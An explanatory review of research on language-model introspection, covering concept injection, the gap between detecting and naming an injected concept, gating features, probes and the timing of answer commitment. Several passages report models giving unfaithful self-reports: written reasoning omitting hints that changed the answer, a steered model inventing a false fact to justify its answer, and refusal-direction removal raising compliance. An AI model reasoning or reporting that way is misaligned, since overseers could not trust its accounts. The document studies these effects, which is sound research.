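# Premature commitment in language models' self-reports, and ways to delay it

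## How a language model reports on itself, and what it means to answer too early

A language model's self-report is a statement about its own internal state, such as what it is representing or how confident it is. People already rely on self-reports when they ask a model how sure it is, or read its written reasoning as an account of how it reached an answer. Most self-reports are hard to check because nobody knows the internal state independently of the report. Since 2025, several research groups have avoided this problem by planting a known concept inside a model and asking the model what is there.

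In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tell a model that they can insert "thoughts" into its neural network and will do so on half the trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. In a sample reply they wrote for the AI model that graded the trials, the model says it detects a thought about apple, when the injected concept was "algorithms". The mistake is typical, since "apple" made up about three quarters of the wrong names they collected from Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

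The reply is right that someone has tampered with the model but wrong about how. Wrong names also usually appear earlier in a reply than right ones. This suggests premature commitment, or settling on an answer before using the evidence that could support or change it. If so, making the model wait might help, depending on how it produces a name.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This is autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole reply $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

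$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The probabilities at each step sum to one, so the model always emits a token and cannot pause. It also cannot erase a token it has emitted. It can write "wait, no" after a wrong word, but that word stays in the text, and the model conditions every later token on it.

Once a model has written "The thought is about", it nearly always names a subject next, whether or not it has anything to base the name on. After "I", the reply could continue in almost any way, and after "I detect", it could still continue "nothing unusual". But "The thought is about" needs a noun. "Something I can't make out" would be grammatical, but few people write that, so a model trained on human text gives it little probability.

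In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a clear example of a default guess, which is a name that a model gives whatever thought was injected, or even when none was. They started Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, though they had injected nothing. The most likely next word was "elephant".

A prefill is text that an experimenter puts at the start of a model's reply, which the model must continue as if it had written it. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) gives an example in which the prefill ends on an open quotation mark, just after "The thought is about the word", and the next token counts as the answer. With "lightning" injected, both models in the example, Mamba-3 and Nemotron, ranked "lightning" first. Without the injection, it ranked 18,967th in one and 25,338th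 in the other. Across all the concepts, the right word came first in 49 of 101 cases for Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 for Nemotron. So a model can name an injected concept when the prefill sets up a place for it, but the test doesn't show whether either model would have claimed to detect anything unprompted.

It helps to know roughly what happens inside one step. At each token position the model keeps a long vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$ turns that vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion too early on purpose. It takes the vector $h_\ell$ at a middle layer $\ell$ and computes

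$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

to see which tokens that layer favours. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, this assumes that every layer encodes things in the same coordinates as the last one. The assumption is reasonable late in the network and poor early on, so a blank reading from an early layer means little.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

The experiment that set the pattern is by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the method concept injection. He first needs a vector that stands for a concept. He gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and records its activations on the last token before the reply. He does the same for many other words, averages those, and subtracts:

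$$v_c = a_c - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} a_b$$

Here $a_c$ is the recording for the concept $c$, and $B$ is the set of other words. The subtraction removes whatever the prompts have in common and leaves, roughly, what is specific to bread.

He then runs the "injected thought" conversation and adds the vector to the residual stream at one layer:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_c$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The injection starts at the line break before "Trial 1" and continues through the model's whole reply, so the vector still affects the model as it writes. The prompt text stays the same throughout, so the model can't learn the concept by reading it. Control trials use the same conversation with no injection, because without them a model that always answered yes would appear to detect every injection.

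Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect something, and then name the right concept. The model never claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials, which is still compatible with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 3%. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, but both are 2025 models, so the 20% figure doesn't show what current models can do.

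Lindsey also tested whether injection just makes the model say yes. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the rate of yes answers didn't rise. In another version, he invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it had no reason to claim a detection just to mention the injected word. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

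In one failure, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting a thought and then added that the ocean remained calm. Some versions of the Claude models, trained to avoid refusals, claimed detections on control trials. One of them, a variant of Opus 4, most often named "apple" and "elephant".

Not every study finds that language models can detect changes to their internals. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internals of eight open models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing, with a pooled score of 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. His models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and his alterations differed from Lindsey's, so the two results can both be right. But together they mean we can't assume that language models in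 general have this ability.

### Detecting a thought and naming it

Claiming that something was injected is detection. Naming the concept correctly is identification. The trial with the apple is a success at one and a failure at the other, and a single success rate hides that. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, keep four rates apart:

| Rate | What it measures |
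|---|---|
| Detection | $P(\text{detect} \mid \text{injection})$ |
| False positive | $P(\text{detect} \mid \text{no injection})$ |
| Introspection | $P(\text{detect and identify} \mid \text{injection})$ |
| Forced identification | $P(\text{identify} \mid \text{prefill and injection})$ |

The last uses a prefill that already claims detection, so a model that would have denied everything still has to produce a name.

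Macar and colleagues argue that naming a concept added to a model's network is less impressive than detecting that one was added. Adding a "bread" direction late in the network pushes the model towards the word "bread", and that push is enough to make it say the word. To answer yes or no correctly when asked about an added concept, the model has to register that its state doesn't fit the conversation, which a push towards "bread" doesn't by itself make it do. Lindsey makes the same point with a thought experiment. Suppose a model is stimulated so that it leans towards the word "love", then asked what it is thinking about. It starts "I am thinking about", and the next word is "love". The report is accurate, but the model need not have recognised the state before the sentence required a noun.

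Models report detecting an injected concept much more often than they name it correctly. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B. The model claimed detection in 53.9% of coherent replies at the best layer, while correct naming peaked at 13.9% across layers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the peaks were 31.7% and 12.9%. The naming figures are generous because the grader was instructed to accept close relatives of the concept, such as "birds" for "sparrow". The detection figures also need some discounting because, at one of the better settings, Qwen with an injected concept claimed 29% of the time that it could feel its hands.

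The gap between detecting an injected concept and naming it can be even wider. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61% of concept injections with no false positives, but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials. Under the same steering, it named the concept more often (8.7%) when it wasn't asked about its thoughts.

A model can also name an injected concept correctly because it often gives that name anyway. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected "programming" into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model predicted "programming" 99.7% of the time. When they injected something else, it still predicted "programming" 43% of the time on average. Any scoring of identification needs to account for how often the model would have given the same name without that injection.

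There is evidence that detecting an injection and naming its content rely on partly separate machinery. Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma3-27B to one set of components and found that naming relied mostly on others, in later layers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found a similar split in a simpler task, where the model must say which of ten positions in the text received the injection, or "none". One small group of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions) influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. This task tests whether the model can locate the injection, not whether it can name the content, so it is only indirect evidence for the split between detecting and naming. Still, it makes the apple reply less odd,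 since it suggests how a model can detect an injection but describe it poorly.

### Why waiting cuts both ways

The natural remedy for names that come too early is to let the model write more before it gives one, but this conflicts with one of Lindsey's conditions for introspection. He requires that the internal state influence the report without passing through the model's own earlier output. A report doesn't count as introspection if someone could work it out by reading what the model had already written.

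Suppose a model injected with the concept "ocean" writes three sentences that increasingly mention tides and calm water, then says that the injected thought is about the ocean. This answer is correct, and may be useful to a user who wants to know whether someone has tampered with the model, but someone who had only the transcript could have given the same answer. Something similar happened when Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" into Opus 4.1 at a late layer. The model first denied having an injected thought, wrote that its state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", broke off, and only then reported a detection and named the concept.

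Each extra word gives the planted concept more time to displace the default guess, and it also adds clues to the text. If the model names the concept correctly after forty words, either effect could be responsible, and counting correct answers won't show which.

Zou and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the first output token, before the model has written anything it could read. Gemma-3-12B still picked the right position in 66% of injected trials on average, against 10% for guessing, so at least one kind of report does not depend on the model reading its own text. A one-token test cannot measure the effect of delay, but Ferrara's design could. He asks the question either right after the intervention or after the model finishes its task, and in a masked version of the delayed question, he hides the task and the model's answer. Comparing the two delayed versions would separate the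 effect of time from the effect of self-reading, but his models performed at chance whether he asked early or late, so there was no effect to separate.

### Evidence, preference, word

"Too early" needs a reference point, and there are three moments it could refer to.

Evidence about the content becomes available when the activations carry something that would distinguish "algorithms" from "apple". Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one had been changed. Early in the model's training, a probe reading the position where the answer was due identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of base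 training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. This result again concerns where an injection was made, not what it was. The probe was also right 37.2% of the time before any training, when the weights were random, so activations can contain information that the network has no means of using.

Another is when the model's preference settles. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, call this the commitment time, roughly the point after which the model's own probabilities favour its eventual answer and never switch back. The transcript doesn't show this point, but it can sometimes be detected in the model's internal activity. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers ask Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" tops the internal readout just before Claude writes the word, and when the researchers swap the internal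 pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude answers rugby.

The last of the three comes at the first token from which a reader could tell what the answer is. Zhang and colleagues call it the answer onset, and it is the only one an ordinary user sees.

In a good self-report, the model processes the evidence, then forms a preference for an answer, then writes that answer. Commitment is premature when the preference settles before the evidence has affected it. Telling a model to write a paragraph before it names an answer delays the answer, but improves it only if the preference can still change during that paragraph and there is evidence left to change it.

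Lederman and Mahowald think that the model detects a disturbance but has no introspective access to its content. If so, waiting doesn't help by itself, and the correct names that come later result from continued steering. Two other explanations give the model more to work with. The content may be present in the middle layers but weakened before it reaches the output, or the answer may be fixed before the model writes it, so that writing more words first only delays its appearance.

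## The view that the content is there but held back

A model that gives a wrong name, or denies there is anything to name, may still have the right answer in its activations. According to this view, something late in the network keeps the answer out of the text. The remedy would then be to ask the question or train the model differently. Extra words before the answer would help only if they happened to remove the obstacle.

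Some denials contain hints of the concept that the model fails to report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues injected the concept "mirrors" into Gemma3-27B 100 times, and the model never reported an injection. In one reply it denied detecting anything, then mentioned "the inherent limitations of self-perception". This is weak evidence that the concept influenced the reply, since a conversation about introspection could lead to that phrase anyway. To show that a model is holding something back, researchers need to read its internal state just before it answers.

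### A concept injected earlier in the conversation

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. A transformer stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it reads and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers add a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processes a prewritten first exchange. They then remove the vector and ask the model, in a new user message, whether it detects an injected thought in its previous message. They prefill the reply with "The answer is" and record the probability that the next token is "yes".

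The wording is the same with and without an injection, as in Lindsey's experiment. But the vector, unlike in that experiment, is removed before the model answers, so it can't push the model towards a word. Only the stored keys and values from the first exchange differ. Because the researchers look at a single token, the model can't build up to an answer over several tokens.

With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, so anyone who only sampled replies would conclude that the model detected nothing. The researchers then added to the prompt an explanation of how a transformer could draw on its earlier internal states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With these additions, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The model still had to answer at the same token, so delay did not cause the improvement.

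In the logit lens, the probability of "Yes" starts to rise around layer 48, a few layers after the last injected one. It approaches 100% between layers 58 and 62, then drops sharply in the last two or three layers. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also show a drop in their final layers. The logit lens is fairly reliable this late in a network, so the drop probably reflects something the model does and not just a fault of the method.

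Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible causes but don't test them. Training on human feedback may have discouraged claims to unusual abilities. Such claims may also be rare in the model's pretraining text, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default.

A prompt that wrongly told the model that researchers had altered its weights did about as well as the accurate document, so the document doesn't seem to have worked by teaching the model something true about itself. The best detection came from asking vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, with a page of meaningless filler Latin added. This reached a balanced accuracy of 84%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%. The vague question is also easier, because a model could answer it from the concept's lingering influence without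 noticing that anyone had interfered.

A prompt that improves one model's accuracy can greatly reduce another's. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document cut balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because the false positive rate rose to 97%. So anyone who changes the prompt to draw out a hidden detection needs to run control trials with that model and that prompt. Otherwise, a prompt that makes the model say yes to everything looks like a success.

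### Choosing from a list of nine

To test whether the model can identify an injected concept, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inject one of nine concepts, show the model a numbered list of all nine plus "no injection", and ask for a number. They shuffle the list between trials, so "truth" might be number 6 on one trial and 2 on the next. An injection that only makes the model more likely to say the word "truth" therefore won't produce the right digit.

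In a LessWrong post about their work, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues explain that Qwen could not identify concepts without the list. When it had to name them freely, it tended towards generic guesses. A list without "apple" rules out that default guess, so the model has to choose among options that include the right one.

The researchers measure success by mutual information, which is how much the model's choice depends on what they injected:

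$$I = H(\text{choice}) - H(\text{choice} \mid \text{injected concept})$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Each bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Nine equally likely concepts have an entropy of $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, so a model would score 3.17 if its choice always revealed the injected concept and 0 if its choice had nothing to do with it. Qwen scored 0.61 bits with the plain prompt, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about six equally likely concepts. The explanatory document raised the score to 1.05 bits, equivalent to about four remaining concepts, and the best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, equivalent to just under three.

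Mutual information doesn't measure accuracy, though. A model that answered "bread" every time someone injected "cats", and "cats" every time someone injected "bread", would get full marks for both. It is worth looking at the choices themselves, here with the explanatory document:

| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
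| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The model put an average of about 30% of its probability on the right concept, compared with 11% for guessing. Even with "apple" off the list, its choices were skewed, with "programming" and "truth" together making up three quarters of them. "Love" scored much lower than "programming" but is better evidence of content, because the model chose it eight times as often when it was injected as it did on average. For "bread", there is no sign that any content reached the model's answers.

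The researchers read these choices at layer 62, before the final drop, and left out the probability the model gave to "no injection". The figures therefore describe what the model favours shortly before it answers, and the answers a user sees would be worse. This fits the idea that the model holds content back, but it also means that the list alone isn't enough to produce a good self-report.

It is also unclear whether a single obstacle limits both detection and identification. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that improved one tended to improve the other, with a correlation of 0.68. But in the two larger models, the correlations were about 0.2 and not statistically significant.

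### How Gemma says no by default

Macar and colleagues get closer to the obstacle itself. They break down the activity in Gemma3-27B's layers into features, each of which responds to some recognisable pattern, such as geological terms or the words before an emphatic "no". Detection works roughly like this:

1. The researchers add the concept vector at layer 37 of 62.
2. In the layers just after that, many features become more active as the injection gets stronger. The paper calls them evidence carriers. Some match the concept, such as a geology feature for "granite", while others respond to things like interjections in informal writing.
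3. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in layer 45 and beyond. Gate features are most active when there is no injection, and they push the model towards "no".
4. Once the gates are quiet enough, "no" loses its advantage and the model can report a detection.

To test whether the gates matter, the researchers injected concepts while holding up to 200 gate features at their levels without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' low levels from injected runs into runs with no injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Features that push towards "yes" had no measurable effect. So Gemma seems to say yes when an injection suppresses the features that make it say no.

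This is a good explanation of why a model might deny an injection that has left clear traces. For example, Gemma never detected "monuments", even though the evidence carriers suppressed the most important gate, because they didn't suppress it enough to change the answer from "no".

This view explains wrong names much less well. When a prefill forced Gemma to name something, resetting the gates reduced correct names only modestly, from 57.7% to 46.2%, as one would expect if naming relies mostly on other components. The model can also give a wrong name, such as "apple", after the gate opens and it says "yes". Even for the concepts that Gemma detected at least 90% of the time, it named the right one in only 66.1% of the trials where it detected something.

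The gates also complicate the idea that training has covered up an ability the model used to have. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as it did with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, useful detection first appeared after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The training that encourages a model to say no by default also seems to make its claims of detection informative.

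Much detection can still be recovered after that training. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations most associated with refusing requests, and at a fairly weak injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. The rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained five open models to prefer replies that affirm having internal states over replies that deny it, which mostly improved detection. Training the models to sound more tentative made no difference.

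Their most persuasive result comes from a bias vector, a single list of numbers that they added to Gemma's activations on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. At the best layer, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, and detection with the right name rose by 54.7, with no false positives. The vector is the same whatever concept the researchers inject, so the information about which concept to name has to come from the injection, through weights that the training didn't change.

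The bias vector also made Gemma's replies to the introspection question much shorter. If Gemma needed to write at length before giving a correct name, shorter replies should have made it less accurate, but it became far more accurate. This is among the most direct evidence that better elicitation can achieve what people might otherwise try to achieve by delaying the answer.

But the vector doesn't improve self-reports in general. The researchers also gave Gemma test questions with hints. Among cases where a hint changed Gemma's answer, the vector reduced the share in which its written reasoning mentioned the hint, from 37.5% to 21.5% on one benchmark and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another. It also made Gemma worse at recognising replies that someone else had written for it, from 36.3% to 16.1%. The vector seems to make Gemma more assertive, which helps when the problem is an overcautious "no"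 but hurts when the model should say more about how it reached an answer.

### Training models to name the concept at once

A bias vector changes very little about a model. Two other groups trained models more thoroughly and stopped the injection before the reply began.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones, injecting each concept only at the last token of the prompt. Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts. Gemma 2 9B named the most, at 78.2%. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% and named only 29.1%. No model had false positives in the main test's 125 trials without an injection, but Gemma had a false positive rate between 4% and 6% in a separate test that varied the position of the injection.

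In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman used Gemma 3 27B, the model whose gates Macar and colleagues had studied. They injected concepts across the prompt at normal strength, whereas earlier experiments had often multiplied the vector by two to four. After training, the model detected every injection of an unseen concept and never reported an injection when there was none. It named the concept correctly 84.6% of the time, and some of its mistakes were close, such as "perspicuity" for "perception".

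These models name the concept almost immediately. In the replies that Fonseca Rivera and Africa used for training, the name comes after two to six words, as in "Anomaly detected:" followed by the concept. Thompson and colleagues ask for a single word, so the name is the whole answer.

Trained models can name an injected concept correctly in their first word, even though the injection has stopped by then. This shouldn't be possible if the evidence always had to build up while the model writes. So even if that buildup explains why correct names come late in untrained models, the delay is not inherent to language models, at least for concepts injected in this way.

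It doesn't follow that the untrained models were holding the name back. Training may have taught them to read information that they previously couldn't use at all, like the information that Rubin and colleagues' probe found in an untrained network. "Held back" should mean that the model already does most of the computation needed to use the information, not just that the information is somewhere in the activations.

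Some evidence supports this view. Thompson and colleagues found that their detection training converged in less than one pass through the data, which suggests that the model didn't have much to learn. Fonseca Rivera and Africa traced injected vectors through Gemma 2 9B. In the trained model, later layers gradually rotate vectors for different concepts towards a shared direction that signals "detected". The untrained model also transforms them in a regular way, but towards a direction that doesn't trigger a detection in the trained model. Training appears to have redirected an existing process.

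Other results suggest that naming has to be learned separately. Thompson and colleagues trained one version of Gemma only to say whether there was an injection. It detected every injection, but when asked to name what had been injected, it was right just 2.6% of the time. If one obstacle had been blocking both answers, removing it for detection should have led to many more correct names. The bias vector improved both detection and naming, but its training examples included the names.

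The learned detection is also narrow. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used several methods to build vectors for the same kinds of concept, and scaled them to the same size. Their trained Gemma detected 89% of the vectors made with the method used in training, but only 1% of those made with principal component analysis, which pointed in rather different directions. Training seems more likely to have taught the model to spot one family of vectors than to have uncovered a general awareness of its internal states.

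Training can also make a model worse in other ways. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0% after training. Reducing the strength of the learned changes by a tenth kept detection intact but brought the maths score back to only 33.2%. The trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%. A developer who wants better self-reports from a working model has good reason to try a list or a different prompt first.

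### Whether a stored trace is enough

According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald see the same pattern in two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, where "yes" becomes more likely in the middle layers and less likely again near the end. But Lederman and Mahowald object to treating a readable concept as something the model has recognised. Injecting "love" leaves traces of that concept in the stored activations, and those traces can affect later processing. These lasting effects are unsurprising, and they don't show whether the model can introspect on them.

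The shuffled list partly answers this objection. To favour the right digit, later processing has to connect the trace with one line of the list, so the trace influences the answer as well as being detectable by researchers. But that connection needn't involve any recognition. A lingering trace of "love" could make the line with that word on it stand out, much as having just heard a word makes it easier to spot on a page. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the injected representation persists and that the model uses it to answer.

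A model with better access to the concept should be able to answer questions about it as well as name it. Thompson and colleagues tested this by asking their trained model about the concept while telling it not to give the name. In six trials, they asked whether the concept was living or nonliving. The model answered "living" for "concrete", "symbols" and "spears", and for "popes" it ignored the instruction and answered "Popes". When asked where one might find tulips, it answered "the tulip festival!". These tests are very small, but they fit Lederman and Mahowald's objection better than the view that the model already had the content and was only held back from reporting it.

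How much this matters depends on what the report is for. A trace that reliably produces the right word is enough for a user who only wants to know which concept someone injected, so there is no reason to delay the model's answer. It isn't enough for a user who wants to know where the concept came from. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite experiments by Shashwat Singh and colleagues in which models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to the text they were reading.

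### Whether injection only makes the model less sure

Another objection is that an injection might change the model's yes/no answers just by disrupting it and making it less certain of whatever it was going to say. The usual answer to "Do you detect an injected thought?" is a confident "no", so a less certain model will say yes more often without having detected anything. Macar and colleagues describe an example from Victor Godet, who found that steering Mistral-22B pushed it towards "yes" about as much on "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as on the question about injected thoughts. In other open models, too, the shift tends to depend on how confident the model was beforehand, with firm answers of either kind moving towards the opposite answer.

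Control questions are supposed to rule this out, but they can mislead. Let $d$ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". Considering only those two answers, the probability of "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

If an injection raises $d$ from −8 to −4, the probability of a yes goes from 0.03% to 1.8%, and the model still answers no nearly every time. The same increase from −2 to 2 takes the probability from 12% to 88%. A question with an obvious answer can therefore seem unaffected even when the injection has changed its $d$ as much as any other question's.

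Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do find some effect of uncertainty. The model's answers to questions it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted towards "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points, and with several prompts they shifted more than its answer to the question about injected thoughts. But the researchers also replaced the concept vector with random noise of the same size. Across 16 prompts, noise raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. Both averages are for the same question, so differences in the model's starting confidence can't explain the gap.

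The effect of the explanatory document is also hard to explain by uncertainty alone. Without the document, the injection raised $d$ from about −6.2 to −5.8. With it, the injection raised $d$ from about −4.8 to −0.4, a shift of 4.4, which matches the figure vgel and colleagues give. If injections simply weakened confident answers, $d$ should have risen more without the document, where the "no" was more confident, but it rose only about a tenth as much.

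The researchers reply mainly by pointing to the model's choices from the list of nine. They had removed the vector before the model chose, so it couldn't push the model towards a word. A model that had only become less sure might spread its choices more evenly, but it would do so in the same way whichever concept they had injected, so the mutual information would be zero. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B it was at least 0.52 bits with each of the 24 prompts.

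## The view that the answer is fixed before it is written

According to this view, a model can write forty words before it gives a wrong name and still have favoured that name from the first word. To test this, researchers have to measure the model's preference separately from the text that expresses it.

### Measuring when a preference settles

Zhang and colleagues do this with simple arithmetic. They ask Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model has to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". After every token of the reply, the researchers calculate how probable each verdict would be if it came next.

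For a possible ending $y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the score after $t$ tokens of the reply is

$$S_t(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x,\, r_{1:t},\, y_{<i})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r_{1:t}$ is the reply so far. The log-odds between the two answers are

$$\delta_t = S_t(\text{yes}) - S_t(\text{no})$$

This works like the score difference $d$ in the last section, but it covers a whole ending, and researchers can calculate it at any point in the reply. A value of 2 means that "yes" has about 88% of the two answers' combined probability.

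For the answer onset, a fixed reading rule $\pi$, which extracts the answer from the text, takes the place of a human reader:

$$\tau_{\text{onset}}=\min\{t : \pi(r_{1:t}) \text{ is defined}\}$$

Let $a_t$ be the answer that $\delta_t$ favours and $a^*$ the answer the model eventually writes. For the commitment time, it isn't enough that the preference has stopped switching. It must also have reached a margin $\gamma$:

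$$\tau_{\text{commit}}=\min\{t<\tau_{\text{onset}} : a_t=a^*,\ |\delta_t|\ge\gamma,\ a_s=a^* \text{ for all } s \in [t,\tau_{\text{onset}})\}$$

The lead is the distance between the two, and the main experiments use $\gamma=2$:

$$L=\tau_{\text{onset}}-\tau_{\text{commit}}$$

Suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 6 and 2, and the model writes only the last three lines of the template. With invented values of $\delta_t$, the reply might go like this:

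| $t$ | Token | $\delta_t$ | Favoured answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | total | +2.6 | yes | 93% |
| 2 | = | +0.8 | yes | 69% |
| 3 | 15 | −1.4 | no | 80% |
| 4 | parity | −1.8 | no | 86% |
| 5 | = | −2.3 | no | 91% |
| 6 | odd | −6.0 | no | 99.8% |
| 7 | Verdict | −7.1 | no | 99.9% |
| 8 | : | −7.5 | no | 99.9% |
| 9 | no | | | |

The answer onset is token 9. The model strongly favours "yes" at token 1, but it later switches, so token 1 doesn't count as the commitment time. It first favours "no" at token 3, but by less than the required margin. Token 5 is the first to meet every condition, so the commitment time is 5 and the lead is 4 tokens. The commitment time is only known once the reply is finished, so someone watching at token 1 would have predicted the wrong answer with 93% confidence.

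### What a lead of 17 tokens means

In the real experiment, the mean lead was between 17 and 20 tokens in three versions of the even-or-odd task, and 31 tokens in a task where the model said whether the first two numbers added up to more than the last two.

The decision often came later than these figures suggest. In the even-or-odd task, the median lead was only 9 or 10 tokens, or a line or two of the template. By that point the model has typically written the total, and perhaps "even" or "odd" as well, so a human reader could work out the verdict before the reading rule can detect it. The model's preference also switched sides an average of two to seven times per reply. The model seems to do the sum before it settles on an answer.

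The comparison task is better evidence for early settling. The verdict came after about 37 tokens, so a lead of 31 means the preference had typically settled before the model finished writing its first sum. The model was right 84% of the time. Of its ten wrong answers, eight had settled before the verdict appeared, with a mean lead of 19 tokens, compared with 33 for the right answers. So the measure tracks what the model is going to say, whether or not it is true, and earlier decisions in this task were no less accurate than later ones.

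Zhang and colleagues note that their experiments cover only tasks with two possible answers, and that the model always wrote its most probable token. The result also depends on which endings the researchers score. With stricter templates, the mean lead fell to between 3.5 and 13.7 tokens. They also tested a simple rule for detecting commitment as it happens, which stopped when $\delta_t$ passed 2 and its recent sign was stable. On the even-or-odd tasks, this rule did little better than chance because it usually stopped at the very start. Rules tuned to each task on separate examples were right at least 89% of the time.

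The study also doesn't show that the settled preference causes the answer. When the researchers pushed the model's activations in the direction that best tracked $\delta_t$, the log-odds moved by about 0.12 on average, compared with a typical margin of 2.6. In a small test, no final answers changed.

### Decisions that a probe can read before any reasoning

Other researchers find signs of a decision before the model has written anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five small instruction-tuned models yes/no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and told them to reason step by step. They used a probe to predict each model's answer from its internal state just before the reasoning began. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives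 0.5. The AUC was between 0.81 and 1.00 on three of the four tasks, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped the most.

Steering the models along the probe's direction often flipped their answers. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support the answer it was being steered towards. But the researchers steered the models at every token of the reasoning, so the flips don't show that the answer was already fixed in the model's state before the first word.

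Another of their tests suggests that the model hadn't settled on its answer, at least not irrevocably. On questions about anachronisms, the probe predicted the answers almost perfectly. Yet when the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with a version that contained a mistake, more than half of the answers flipped in every model. A probe can therefore predict an answer that later text can still change. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports a similar pattern for decisions about whether to call an external tool. A probe could predict these decisions with over 90% accuracy before any reasoning, but its accuracy fell during the reasoning.

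Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied whether reasoning models refuse or comply with a request. In four open models, a probe on the first token of the reasoning predicted the outcome with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy. A probe given only the first word performed close to chance, so the information was in the activations and not in the text.

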